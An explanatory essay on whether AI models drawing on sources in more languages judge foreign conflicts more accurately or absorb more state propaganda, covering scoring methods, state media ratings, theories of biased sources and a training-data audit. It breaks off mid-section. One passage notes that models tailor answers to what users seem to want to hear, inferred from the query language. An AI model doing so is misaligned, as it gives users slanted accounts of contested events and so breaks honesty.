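# Does reading sources in more languages make AI judgments about foreign conflicts more accurate or more propagandized?

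## What language coverage means and how a judgment about a war can be scored

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, answer questions about wars and territorial disputes in dozens of languages. They learned from text in many languages, and many can also search the web before answering. Some of that text comes from governments that are parties to the dispute the user is asking about. It is an open question whether drawing on more languages makes a model's account of a foreign war more accurate or just adds more propaganda. The question is hard to settle partly because a model can draw on a language in three different ways, and evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about another.

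Suppose three people ask the same chatbot whether Crimea belongs to Russia or Ukraine, one in Russian, one in Ukrainian and one in English. Russia seized the peninsula in 2014 and has governed it since, while the UN General Assembly has repeatedly affirmed that it is part of Ukraine. The language each person types in is the query language. The training languages are those of the text the model has already learned from, which supplies what it can recall about Crimea. If the chatbot runs a search first, the language of each article it finds is a source language. A question in English can turn up a court ruling in Ukrainian and a news report in Russian, which a model trained mostly on English then has to interpret.

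Most training text comes from the web. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, publishes regular snapshots of web pages, and developers filter these to remove junk and duplicates. The large commercial labs rarely disclose their training text, so researchers study open collections. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) uses two of them. FineWeb holds more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from snapshots between 2013 and 2025, and FineWeb-2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. During training, a program feeds the model a stretch of this text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. This step does not test whether a sentence is true. If most Russian pages call Crimea a Russian region, those words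 become a likely continuation of a Russian sentence about Crimea. Measuring how far this effect carries over into English requires an experiment. Developers then train the model further on how to behave in conversation, which can strengthen or weaken what it learned from the web.

In retrieval, software turns the user's question into a search, selects documents and adds passages from them to the model's input alongside the question. The model's internal numbers stay the same, but the next user may get different documents and a different answer. According to earlier studies that Li and colleagues cite, multilingual search systems favor documents in the language of the question or in languages with a lot of text. In everyday use, the query language and the source language therefore tend to change together. Someone who switches from English to Russian may change both, so an experiment has to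 hold one of them constant.

Asking a model the same question in different languages does not show how training data or source articles in those languages affect its judgments. In a small Carnegie Endowment test, reported in *The World According to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Ülgen (2025) asked Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, whether Russia's concerns about NATO enlargement were valid. The English answer described them as "not entirely valid" and the Chinese answer as "reasonable". This was one exchange with a model that is now old, so it is no guide to how current models behave. Even a large and careful version of the test would not show whether Chinese text in the training data had made Qwen's English answer better or worse, or how Qwen would respond if given Chinese articles to read. The answer could also have shifted for reasons other than stored knowledge, since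 models are known to tailor answers to what users seem to want to hear, and the language of a question is a strong hint about who is asking.

### Four kinds of question

Which army shelled an apartment block on a given night is a checkable fact, and investigators can often establish it from craters, munition fragments and video matched to a location. On questions like this, a better model is one that is right more often. The scoring should also give credit for answering "not yet established" when the evidence was inconclusive, because otherwise a model that guesses confidently will outscore one that waits for more evidence.

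The number of deaths in a war also has a true value, but usually nobody has counted them all. A sensible test is how close the model's estimate comes to the best later count, and whether about nine in ten of the ranges it gives with 90% confidence contain the later figure. Reading both sides' sources is not enough to pass this test. Suppose an army has lost 30,000 soldiers, but its government admits to 10,000 and the enemy claims 80,000. Splitting the difference gives 45,000, which is 50% too high. To do better, the model needs some idea of how much each source understates or overstates the losses, or an independent count from a third source.

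Questions of contested status or blame are harder to score. Asking whose Crimea is combines four questions: who governs it, who claims it, which other governments recognize each claim, and who ought to have it. Only the last can't be checked. Questions of blame also combine checkable facts, such as who crossed the border first, with judgments the two sides will never agree on, such as whether an earlier provocation excuses it.

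Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, faced this problem when they built BorderLines, a set of 726 multiple-choice questions about 251 disputed territories. They asked each question in English and in the languages of the claimant countries. In their opening example, about Ceuta, a Spanish-governed city on the African coast that Morocco claims, the model answered "Spain" in Spanish and English, and "Morocco" in Arabic. They compared answers with a Wikipedia list that names a single controlling country for 161 of the territories and leaves 90 without one. Because the territories are disputed, they called agreement with the list "concurrence" rather than "accuracy". That was sensible, since the list records who controls a territory, which does not settle who has the right to it.

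They do hold that the answer should not depend on who asks. On matters of custom, such as the color of a wedding dress, a model can reasonably answer differently for different cultures, because one custom does not refute another. But two claims to the same land exclude each other. A good answer about a territory's status therefore gets the checkable parts right, says who holds which view on the rest, and does both in the same way for Russian and Ukrainian speakers. Some people would also count it as a failure if a model declined to say that an annexation was illegal. The scorer has to decide whether to count it as one before the test begins, because no data can settle that question.

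Predictions are the easiest judgments to score. "Will the ceasefire still hold on June 30?" can be answered on that date. The forecast is usually graded with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A model that gave 80% scores 0.04 if the ceasefire holds and 0.64 if it collapses. A single forecast proves very little, since even perfectly calibrated 80% forecasts fail one time in five, so the method needs many questions. It also needs a neutral party to decide, for example, whether a ceasefire with nightly shelling "held".

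### Accuracy, consistency and tilt

Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that match what happened. Cross-language consistency is how often the model gives the same answer to the same question in different languages. Language tilt is a systematic shift in the answers toward the side whose language the user is writing in. Researchers can measure consistency and tilt without knowing what happened, but both are poor substitutes for accuracy.

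Suppose two invented countries, Arland and Belland, are at war. Each has carried out five strikes on hospitals, and investigators have established who was behind all ten. One model blames Belland for every strike, whether it is asked in Arlandic or Bellandic, so it gets five right in each language. A second model gets eight right in each language, but its mistakes favor the user's side. In Arlandic it blames Belland for two of Arland's strikes, and in Bellandic it blames Arland for two of Belland's.

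| | Accuracy | Same answer in both languages | Strikes blamed on Belland, in Arlandic / in Bellandic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 50% | 100% | 10 / 10 |
| Second model | 80% | 60% | 7 / 3 |

The first model is perfectly consistent and shows no tilt, yet it is no better than a coin toss at identifying who fired. It is also heavily biased, but tilt doesn't measure this bias because it is the same in every language. The second model contradicts itself on four strikes out of ten but is still much more useful. Conflicting answers about the same strike prove that at least one is wrong, but a model can also give the same wrong answer in every language. BorderLines also scores factual recall, consistency and geopolitical bias separately.

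None of these measures handles framing well, meaning word choice, emphasis and omissions that favor one side without necessarily stating anything false. In March 2014 Vladimir Putin denied that the soldiers without insignia in Crimea were Russian, and in April he acknowledged that Russian servicemen had been there. A fact-checker could mark the denial as false. In ordinary coverage since then, Russian media have stressed who actually controls the territory, while Ukrainian media have stressed whose it is under international law, as Li and colleagues describe in their 2026 paper. "Russia administers Crimea" and "the UN General Assembly regards Crimea as Ukrainian" are both true, so a fact-checker would have nothing to correct, but a reader who sees only one of them gets a lopsided picture.

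A model's judgments can become more accurate and more propagandized at the same time. A model that starts reading Russian outlets might get more village names and dates right and, in the same answer, begin to call the invasion of Ukraine a "special military operation". A right-or-wrong score would measure only the improvement. To detect the slant, someone has to list the facts each side considers central, check which of them the answer leaves out, and note whose vocabulary it uses. This takes longer, and careful raters will sometimes disagree.

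### State media and who controls it

Much of the worry about propaganda concerns state media, which are news outlets that a national government owns, runs or heavily influences. The term covers both RT, which the Russian government controls, and the BBC, whose editors are independent. The standard guide to the differences is State Media Monitor, a project of the think tank Media and Journalism Research Center.

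It classes outlets by funding, ownership and editorial control. As State Media Monitor's *The State Media Matrix* sets out the tests, an outlet counts as mainly state-funded if direct state support makes up at least half of its annual budget. It fails the ownership test if the government holds a majority stake or fills most of the board on political grounds. Editorial control is the hardest to assess, and the question there is whether journalists can decide on coverage themselves. The three tests yield seven levels, which run here from most to least controlled:

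| Level | The government's hold on the outlet | Example in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State controlled | Funds it, runs it and sets or approves the editorial line | Xinhua (China) |
| Captured public or state-managed | Owns or manages it, and shapes coverage that way | Daryo.uz (Uzbekistan) |
| Captured private | Has no formal ownership, but gains control of coverage through contracts or advertising | Azam Media (Tanzania) |
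| Independent, state-funded and state-managed | Pays and manages, without direct interference in coverage | TVP (Poland) |
| Independent, state-funded | Pays, but leaves governance and coverage alone | Teleradio-Moldova |
| Independent, state-managed | Owns or governs it, pays less than half, and generally respects its editors | NHK (Japan) |
| Independent public | Has little hold, because funding and governance rules keep it out | KBS (South Korea) |

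Dragomir and Jasin (2025), in *Independence Under Siege*, counted 606 outlets across 170 countries and put 512 of them, or 85%, in the top three levels of the table, which are the controlled or captured ones. Only 19 reached the most independent level. Studies of AI models often simplify the scale. Li and colleagues, for example, merge the top three levels into a "controlled" group and the other four into an "independent" group. In this wider sense, "state-controlled media" means any outlet whose editorial line a government controls.

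Any study that uses these labels inherits their limits. The labels are based on documents and on interviews with local experts and journalists (363 of them for the 2025 edition), with an analysis of news items only in selected countries. They therefore indicate who has power over an outlet, not whether a given article is true. A state-controlled agency can report an earthquake accurately. The labels also change. In 2025 the monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, to "state controlled" after the Trump administration took direct charge of it. A researcher who applies the 2025 labels to older pages therefore counts a 2015 Voice of America story as controlled media, although the monitor still classed the agency as independent in 2024. An outlet's language is also weak evidence of who owns it, since Russia, China and Qatar all publish a great deal of state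 media in English.

Readers increasingly use chatbots to sort through these outlets. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) puts weekly use of AI chatbots for news at 10% across 48 markets, up from 7% a year earlier, and at 16% among people under 35. The institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that only 1% call chatbots their main source of news. Among those who use them for news, a third ask whether a source is reliable and a third translate news into their own language. Governments do similar work on a larger scale. In 2024, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken said American diplomats could already use AI to translate and synthesize news in hundreds of languages (Nextgov, *Blinken spotlights role of AI in diplomacy*, 2024). A CIA official said in an interview carried by The Independent that the agency processes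 "huge amounts of foreign language content" with AI tools. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026), published in the CIA's journal, lists translation and cross-lingual analysis of foreign reporting among the tasks that suit AI. Pfaff, who teaches at the National Intelligence University and writes in a personal capacity, also warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative.

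## The case for reading every relevant language

Governments paid people to read foreign news long before AI could do it. Britain set up BBC Monitoring in 1939 to translate foreign broadcasts, and the United States started a similar service in 1941. Much of what their staff translated was enemy propaganda, but they translated it because the same broadcasts carried facts that no English-language source had, and because a change in the propaganda could itself be news.

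The same reasoning supports giving AI models text in every relevant language. Some facts about a war appear only in the local press. Each side's press leaves out what embarrasses its own side but has strong reason to print what embarrasses the enemy, so two opposed presses can fill each other's gaps. A person or model that reads sources in only one language, even English, can't see what those sources leave out.

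### What one language leaves out

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which reports a test of chatbots on false stories spread by three governments, includes an example from Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell. While using chatbots for research, Caulfield came across a conspiracy theory that only a Turkish source had debunked. The chatbot found the Turkish text and relayed what it said. Someone searching in English would have found the theory but no rebuttal. Caulfield didn't name the theory, so nobody can check the example, but it fits a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich. According to NPR, Wack found that AI tools make more errors where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In such cases, one good article in a language the AI would otherwise not read could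 change its answer.

Open-source investigators, who work from public photographs, videos and posts, routinely rely on local-language material. After a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, Russia blamed Ukraine. The investigative group Bellingcat searched Russian and Ukrainian social media and found pictures of a military convoy that soldiers and residents had posted. It traced the missile launcher to a Russian brigade based in Kursk, and a Dutch-led criminal investigation reached the same conclusion in 2018. Some of the best evidence against the Russian government's account was in Russian, although investigators also had to match the posts to a place and a date before they could use them as evidence.

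Omission is harder to notice than a false story. *Filtering revolution* (Baum and Zhukov, 2015) compared records of protest and violence in the 2011 Libyan uprising with newspaper coverage in 113 countries. Baum and Zhukov report that newspapers in non-democracies underreported protests, largely ignored the Libyan government's atrocities and overreported those of the rebels. Newspapers in democracies did the opposite. Someone who read only one group would have had a distorted idea of who was killing civilians.

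These biases didn't follow military alliances. According to *News coverage of civil conflict is biased in both democracies and autocracies*, Good Authority's summary of the study, newspapers in NATO countries and in other democracies were equally likely to cover almost every type of violent event. Adding German or Swedish newspapers to British ones would therefore have done little to offset the bias. The reader needed newspapers from a different kind of political system, which reading in another language doesn't guarantee.

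A free press can also hold back a story about its own country's army. *Competition and Truth in the Market for News* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2008) recounts how, in April 2004, CBS obtained photographs of American soldiers abusing detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked the network to wait. CBS waited about two weeks, then broadcast the photographs after learning that the *New Yorker* was about to publish some of them.

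Reading both sides can also undo some framing. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) illustrates this with a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%. One invented newspaper reports growing recession fears and 6.3% unemployment, without giving the earlier rate. Another predicts a turnaround and reports a rise of just 0.2%, without giving the current rate. Someone who reads both can subtract 0.2 from 6.3 to get the earlier rate of 6.1%.

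Their model also explains why more newspapers in the same language may not help. Readers dislike heavy slant, but they also dislike news that contradicts what they already believe. A newspaper does best by moving its report part of the way from the evidence toward its readers' beliefs. Suppose the evidence points to 100 deaths, readers believe the number is 40, and the two dislikes are equally strong. The report that pleases them most is 70. A competitor selling to the same readers will also print 70, so competition lowers the price of the paper but doesn't reduce the slant. Where readers disagree, newspapers slant in different directions, and someone who reads all of them can get an unbiased picture. Mullainathan and Shleifer were thinking of newspapers within one country, but readers in countries at war also hold very different beliefs, and they often read in different languages.

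English sources can be particularly one-sided about a war between two non-English-speaking countries. Li and colleagues extracted individual factual statements from the Russian and Ukrainian state-controlled articles in their collection and grouped them by topic. More than 1,100 of the 1,476 topics in the English articles contained statements from Russian outlets only, while 236 of the 247 topics in the Russian- and Ukrainian-language articles contained statements from both sides. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the English topics are more numerous and probably narrower, and the collection doesn't include private newspapers, which report a great deal about Ukraine in English. Still, it shows that reading the national languages can add the Ukrainian side. For example, Ukrainian outlets supplied 65% of the native-language statements about the North Crimean Canal,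 which carried most of Crimea's fresh water until Ukraine blocked it in 2014.

### When biased sources reveal the truth

Since the 1980s, economists have studied what a reader can learn from sources written to influence the reader's decision. That depends mainly on how easily the writers can lie.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) assumes that sources can hide facts but can't invent them, because the reader can verify whatever they provide. A well-informed reader may then need only one source, because they can draw conclusions from what it leaves out. If a government could clear its air force of blame by publishing a radar track and doesn't publish one, there is probably no such track. A reader who has never heard of radar tracks can't make that inference. For this reader, several competing sources aren't generally enough, although they can be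 if their interests are sufficiently opposed. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's simpler version of the condition, the reader learns the truth if, whatever it is, at least one source wants the reader to know it.

When two countries are at war, reading both languages often fills in what one side leaves out, since each is glad to publish proof of the other's crimes. This doesn't work for facts that embarrass both. If traders on both sides are selling fuel across the front line with their governments' consent, neither country's state media will report it, and reading both languages won't help.

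Opposed sources can also make each other more honest. In the 1870s, when American newspapers were openly partisan, the Crédit Mobilier bribery scandal mainly involved Republican congressmen. Republican papers first dismissed it as libel but eventually reported as many of the key facts as Democratic papers did. Gentzkow and Shapiro suggest that the editors feared losing credibility because some of their readers would learn the facts elsewhere. A language barrier weakens this pressure. An outlet loses little by printing a claim that only the enemy's press contradicts if its readers can't read or don't trust that press. An AI model that reads both would detect the contradiction, but this would give the outlet no more reason to correct itself.

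Many claims about a war can't be checked at the time, so a source can make them up. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) consider a decision maker who consults two biased experts, one after the other, and can't verify what either says. If both experts lean the same way, consulting the second never helps. If they lean in opposite directions, consulting both is always better than consulting one. A single round never reveals everything, but a longer debate with a chance for rebuttal can. This suggests that a model looking up sources should find each side's replies to the other's claims as well as the claims themselves.

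The experts in that model shade their advice, but they still care to some degree about what is true. A government accused of bombing a hospital may want the other side blamed whatever happened. *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) points out that when sources with such opposed interests can lie without consequence, readers learn nothing from their reports. In Vaccari's own model, bigger lies harm the source more, for instance by doing more damage to its reputation. Each source then tells the truth some of the time and exaggerates the rest. A reader who gets two contradictory reports knows that at least one is false and that the truth lies between them, but not how far to correct each, and is sometimes misled. The reader's task is easier when sources exaggerate predictably, as in an earlier model Vaccari cites, where two opposed sources inflate their reports in opposite directions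 by amounts the reader can work out and subtract.

When a question has several parts, there is another way to get at the truth. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 1999) starts with the 1977 debate in Congress over the Clean Air Act, where environmentalists presented evidence almost entirely about health and their opponents almost entirely about jobs. In the simplest version of the model, each of two experts agrees with the decision maker about a different part of the question and disagrees about the other. The decision maker believes each expert only on the part where they agree. Lying about that part would move the decision away from what both of them want, and lying about the other part would have no effect, so neither expert gains by lying. This works as long as the experts' preferred outcomes don't lie on a single straight line through the decision maker's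 own. In the version published in 2002, Battaglini states that the conflict of interest can be arbitrarily large.

A death toll is a single number that one side wants low and the other wants high, so the answers preferred by the two sides and the reader all lie on one line. Battaglini shows that in this case, even a tiny chance of an honest mistake by one expert rules out any arrangement in which both report truthfully. Other questions about the same attack suit the method better. The side under fire has reason to inflate the number of dead but little reason to name the wrong street. The attacker's press may hide the deaths but still report accurately which missile the military fired, if the government wants to show it off. The method requires the reader to know what each side wants, so a model that treats RT and a village newspaper as interchangeable Russian sources can't use it.

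### Sixty deaths or 150

All these theories assume a reader who thinks about motives. A model may do that when it answers a question, but its training favors the most common claims, regardless of who makes them. The relative volume of each side's output therefore matters.

Suppose Arland, in the invented war from the hospital example, shells a town in Belland. Arland's outlets report 60 deaths and Belland's report 150. Weighting the two sides equally gives an estimate of (60 + 150) / 2 = 105. A program might instead weight each side by its number of articles. For a realistic imbalance, suppose Arland has 215,984 articles and Belland has 4,066, the numbers of English articles that Li and colleagues analyzed from Russian and Ukrainian state-controlled outlets. The estimate becomes (215,984 × 60 + 4,066 × 150) / 220,050, or about 62, which is close to Arland's figure even though the program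 read both sides.

The same researchers analyzed 31,000 Russian-language and 17,951 Ukrainian-language articles. Using only the numbers from those articles gives an estimated toll of 93, and pooling them with the English articles gives 67. The next table shows how far off each method would be for three possible true tolls.

| Weighting | Estimate | Error if 75 died | Error if 105 died | Error if 135 died |
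|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each side | 105 | +30 | 0 | −30 |
| By articles in the national languages | 93 | +18 | −12 | −42 |
| By all articles together | 67 | −8 | −38 | −68 |
| By articles in English | 62 | −13 | −43 | −73 |

Adding the national languages to English moves the estimate by only five deaths, because the English articles still outnumber the rest. Weighting the two claims equally gives the true toll only if Arland understates it by as much as Belland overstates it. If 75 people died, pooling all the articles comes closest, but only because the side that publishes more happens to be nearer the truth. If 170 people died, some of them still under the rubble, no weighting of the two claims can produce the true toll.

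A real model is more likely to repeat the more common figure or quote both than to calculate an average. Quoting both is better. Arland has no obvious reason to exaggerate the number of people it killed, so 60 is probably a minimum. Belland has no obvious reason to understate it, so 150 is probably a maximum, at least once the rubble has been searched. Reading Bellandic as well as Arlandic therefore gives a range instead of only a minimum. The width of that range reflects how little outsiders know, and it doesn't depend on how many articles report each figure.

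The range narrows once one side publishes something the other can check. Suppose a Belland newspaper prints the names of 118 victims, and an Arlandic outlet shows that eight of them were soldiers who died elsewhere. The list now supports a figure of 110. The Arlandic outlet checked the list so thoroughly because the two outlets despise each other. The case for wider reading depends on this kind of competition, and following it requires reading both languages.

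### When the local press is censored

Censorship is the most serious problem for this argument. Reading another language helps if it adds independent evidence, but under censorship it may only repeat the same claims. Gentzkow and Shapiro argue that many pieces of evidence lead a rational reader to the truth only if they are independent, and that extra outlets add little if they all reprint the same wire story. In wartime, a thousand articles in a language can come from one defense ministry briefing. Adding more censored languages may not help either. The non-democratic newspapers in the Libyan study tended to lean the same way, and Krishna and Morgan found that a second expert adds nothing when both experts are biased in the same direction.

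The usual reply is that a government doesn't control everything published in its language. Gentzkow and Shapiro describe a model by the economists Besley and Prat that shows why a single outlet outside the government's control matters so much. A government offers newspapers money not to publish a story. If the others accept, a paper that refuses gets an exclusive, so the government must pay every paper as much as that exclusive is worth. If an exclusive is worth 10 and silence is worth 65 to the government, it can afford to pay six papers but not seven, and paying the rest is pointless once one paper has published the story.

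Censors usually rely on threats rather than bribes, and Gentzkow and Shapiro concede in a footnote that this changes the result. If a punishment is frightening enough, the government never has to carry it out, so it can silence seventy papers as easily as seven. More domestic newspapers then offer no protection. An outlet abroad is much harder to threaten, which is why exile media are important to the case for reading the languages of censored countries.

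Russian-language sources contain evidence about the war in Ukraine that official Russian statements leave out. Mediazona, an independent outlet that Russia blocked in 2022, has worked with the BBC's Russian service and volunteers to list Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine by name, using obituaries, social media posts, photographs of graves and reports in Russia's regional press. In September 2022 Russia's defense minister said 5,937 soldiers had died, and the ministry then stopped publishing totals. By mid-2025 the list had more than 100,000 names. Much of the raw material came from inside the censored country, where local papers and officials kept announcing individual funerals. Even a controlled press can therefore contain independent facts, if someone collects the reports that censors allowed.

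In 2017 Radio Free Asia's Uyghur service, whose reporters telephoned police stations and local officials in Xinjiang, was among the first to report mass detentions there. China denied that it was holding people arbitrarily until 2018, when it began to defend the camps as vocational training centers. The United States funded the service through an agency that State Media Monitor now labels state controlled. A filter that removed all state-controlled media would have removed this reporting along with the Chinese government's denials.

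Opposition outlets are biased too. They depend on donors and foreign governments, many of their journalists have personal reasons to hate the government they cover, and the journalists lose contacts at home the longer they are away. These biases are tolerable if they run against the censor's, since biases are useful when they are opposed. The outlets' small output is a bigger problem for an AI model. A few dozen journalists abroad can't publish as much as a state broadcaster, so a model that gives weight to volume will draw mostly on the broadcaster, even in a language where better reporting exists.

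## The case that more languages bring in more state propaganda

The opposite argument starts from that difference in output: a model that learns from another language may mostly be learning another government's side of the story. The argument has four premises:

1. State outlets put a great deal of text online, free of charge and in many languages.
2. Where a government controls the press, rival accounts in the country's language are scarce.
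3. In some languages, one government or a few therefore supply much of the text a model can learn from.
4. The model repeats what it learned from this text without naming the source.

If all four hold, adding a language with a censored press gives a model many of one government's claims and little to check them against.

State outlets can publish for free because they don't depend on readers for money. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, contrasts them with Western newspapers, which often charge readers or block AI companies' software. Al Jazeera, the Qatari network, has more than a million free articles online in English, Arabic and other languages. In late 2025, FDD asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan and told them to cite their sources. It found that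 57% of the responses cited at least one outlet that FDD counts as state-aligned. Much of that figure depends on how one classifies Al Jazeera, which came up for 52% of the questions. Citing an outlet doesn't mean that the model adopted its view, and FDD found that the answers were often more balanced than the articles they linked to.

The evidence for censorship is stronger. Reporters Without Borders rated conditions for the press "difficult" or "very serious" in 52.2% of countries and territories in 2026, up from 13.7% in 2002, according to Sharing4Good's *2026 RSF Index* (2026). Foreign broadcasters used to supply some of the missing reporting, but they are shrinking. Voice of America worked in 49 languages until March 2025 and in eight in October 2026, according to State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025, since updated).

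The fourth premise applies mainly to training. Text from a party newspaper adjusts the same internal numbers as text from an independent one, and the model keeps no reliable record of what it learned from which page. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that extra training on Chinese state-coordinated text made a model more favorable to China's government, and they worry that users will take such answers for neutral information. With retrieval, the user can at least see a link, but that helps only if someone recognizes the outlet. When FDD asked Claude to pick the state-aligned outlets from a list, Claude missed Iran's Press TV.

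### Counting state media in training text

Researchers can measure whether a few governments supply much of the text in some languages. To do this, Li and colleagues built WorldStateMedia, a collection of 118 million state media articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. They started with State Media Monitor's list of outlets and had a language model propose a web address for each. They checked the addresses by hand and searched for replacements for those that didn't work, ending up with 1,183. They then extracted every page from these sites in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, the two open web collections described earlier. They dropped countries with fewer than 10,000 pages and languages with fewer than 100,000 pages of any kind.

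About 79 million of the articles are in English, but many are repeats. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each snapshot of the web but not between snapshots, because models trained that way performed better. An article that stays online can therefore appear many times. Without the repeats, the number of English articles falls to 21 million, and the number in other languages falls from 39 million to 37 million. The larger numbers are the right ones for an audit of training text, since training a model on the whole collection would include the copies.

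The method counts state media only on the outlets' own websites, so it misses a Xinhua story reprinted by a private portal. It probably misses a lot in China, where officials script some stories and many sites carry them. Li and colleagues put state media at 0.2% of Chinese pages. Waight and colleagues searched for matching text instead of matching addresses and found state-coordinated text in 1.64% of Chinese documents, about eight times the share. They used a different web collection, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

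### How much of each language comes from governments

The next table shows some of the languages in the audit. The last column is the product of the two before it and gives the share of all pages in each language that come from state-controlled outlets.

| Language | Pages of all kinds | State media, share of all pages | State-controlled, share of state media | State-controlled, share of all pages |
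|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Turkish | 95 million | 3.4% | 91.4% | 3.1% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% | 0.9% |
| Ukrainian | 53 million | 0.8% | 15.8% | 0.1% |
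| Chinese (Mandarin) | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% | 0.1% |

Uyghur fits the argument best. More than one in six Uyghur pages comes from state media, and at least one in ten comes from a controlled outlet. The controlled share could be higher, because about 40% of the state media pages come from outlets without a label. Belarusian has a similar gap in its labels. But the Uyghur collection is very small, with about 30,000 state media pages against roughly seven million in Russian. Russian state media give a model far more text to learn from, though that text is mixed in with far more pages from shops, forums, blogs and private news sites.

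A large share of state media in a language is not by itself a sign of propaganda. Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in Nigeria and Niger, has a large share, as Uyghur does, but about 97% of its state media pages come from independent state outlets. Few of these pages can come from Nigeria's own state media, since the whole collection has only 323 Nigerian pages in languages other than English. Most of the roughly 40,000 Hausa pages presumably come from foreign public broadcasters with Hausa services, such as the BBC and Germany's Deutsche Welle, and may be some of the best reporting a model can get in Hausa. State media in Norwegian are also independent.

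State-controlled outlets' share of all pages is also a poor guide to their share of pages about a particular war. Most of the web has nothing to do with Crimea, for example. Li and colleagues point out that news pages alone would be a better basis for comparison, but they didn't count them. If one Russian page in 20 were news, state-controlled outlets, at 0.9% of all pages, would supply 18% of Russian news. Their share could be much higher for an attack on a small town that few other sites covered.

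### From 39% to 93% in English

The most striking figure in the audit is about English. In the first snapshot, from 2013, state-controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages. In the last, from mid-2025, they supplied 93%. It would be easy to read this as a flood of propaganda into English training text, or even as meaning that 93% of English news comes from controlled outlets. Neither is right. The percentage leaves out private newspapers and agencies altogether, and state media of every kind made up between 0.2% and 0.6% of English pages throughout. Multiplying the published shares shows what changed:

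| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All state media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| State-controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent state media | 0.22% | 0.01% |

State-controlled outlets barely gained. Independent public broadcasters almost disappeared.

The controlled share of state media rose in two jumps. In 2016 it went from 36% to 60% between two snapshots about four weeks apart, as the number of controlled pages more than doubled. The outlets could not have doubled their archives in a month, so Common Crawl had probably begun to reach more of their pages. By early 2017 controlled outlets made up about 0.4% of English pages, roughly twice their share in 2025. The controlled share of state media then stayed near 60 to 70% until late 2023, reached about 80% during 2024 and climbed to 93% in 2025. This time the number of independent pages fell several-fold, while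 the number of controlled pages changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to independent publishers blocking crawlers, the programs that collect web pages.

Publishers block AI crawlers mainly with a file called robots.txt, which names the crawlers and the parts of the site they should stay out of. Crawlers don't have to obey it, but those of the larger AI companies generally do. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) compared 3,369 news sites that a private ratings group considers reliable with 710 that it considers sources of misinformation. Among sites with such a file, 60% of the reliable ones blocked at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of the others. The figure for reliable sites was 23% in September 2023, so the timing of the rise matches the fall in independent pages. But misinformation sites aren't the same as state-controlled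 media, for which nobody seems to have published a comparable count.

Blocking rates depend on which publishers are counted. *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?*, a count of about 100 leading British and American news sites by the public relations firm BuzzStream, found that 75% block Common Crawl and 71% block at least one crawler that fetches pages while a model is answering. The BBC blocks both kinds. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a running count of 504 publishers by IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, reports that 41.3% block Common Crawl and half block no AI crawler.

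Blocking may also vary widely by country. Thunderbit, a software vendor, reports that 88% of German news sites, 80% of French ones and no Russian ones block AI crawlers. Its sample consists of the world's most visited sites and may include very few Russian newspapers. If the pattern is real, it makes the propaganda argument much stronger, because AI crawlers would be losing access to journalism fastest in the languages with the freest press.

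Publishers went further in 2026. In June, Digital Content Next, a trade body for American publishers, demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting their work and remove what it already has (Southern, *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*, 2026). Reuters and *Time* now block every AI crawler they haven't approved (Southern, *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*, 2026). In October, AI companies promised to honor a single standard instruction, so publishers wouldn't have to list each crawler separately (CNA, *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping*, 2026). That should make blocking easier for small newspapers.

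None of this proves that commercial models have lost the same journalism. OpenAI has signed licenses with the Associated Press, the *Financial Times* and News Corp, among others, so FDD is wrong to write that the leading AI companies don't pay for access to news. But licenses go mostly to large publishers in rich countries. A regional newspaper in Sudan or Armenia is unlikely to get one, even though it may have reported things about a war that nobody else did.

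### Crimea in two languages

Li and colleagues compared Russian and Ukrainian state-controlled media, first in English and then in the national languages. The English comparison covered 215,984 articles from Russian outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. Nearly half of the Russian outlets' articles came from RT, and most of the rest came from the news agencies TASS and Sputnik. All but 17 of the Ukrainian outlets' articles came from one agency, Ukrinform.

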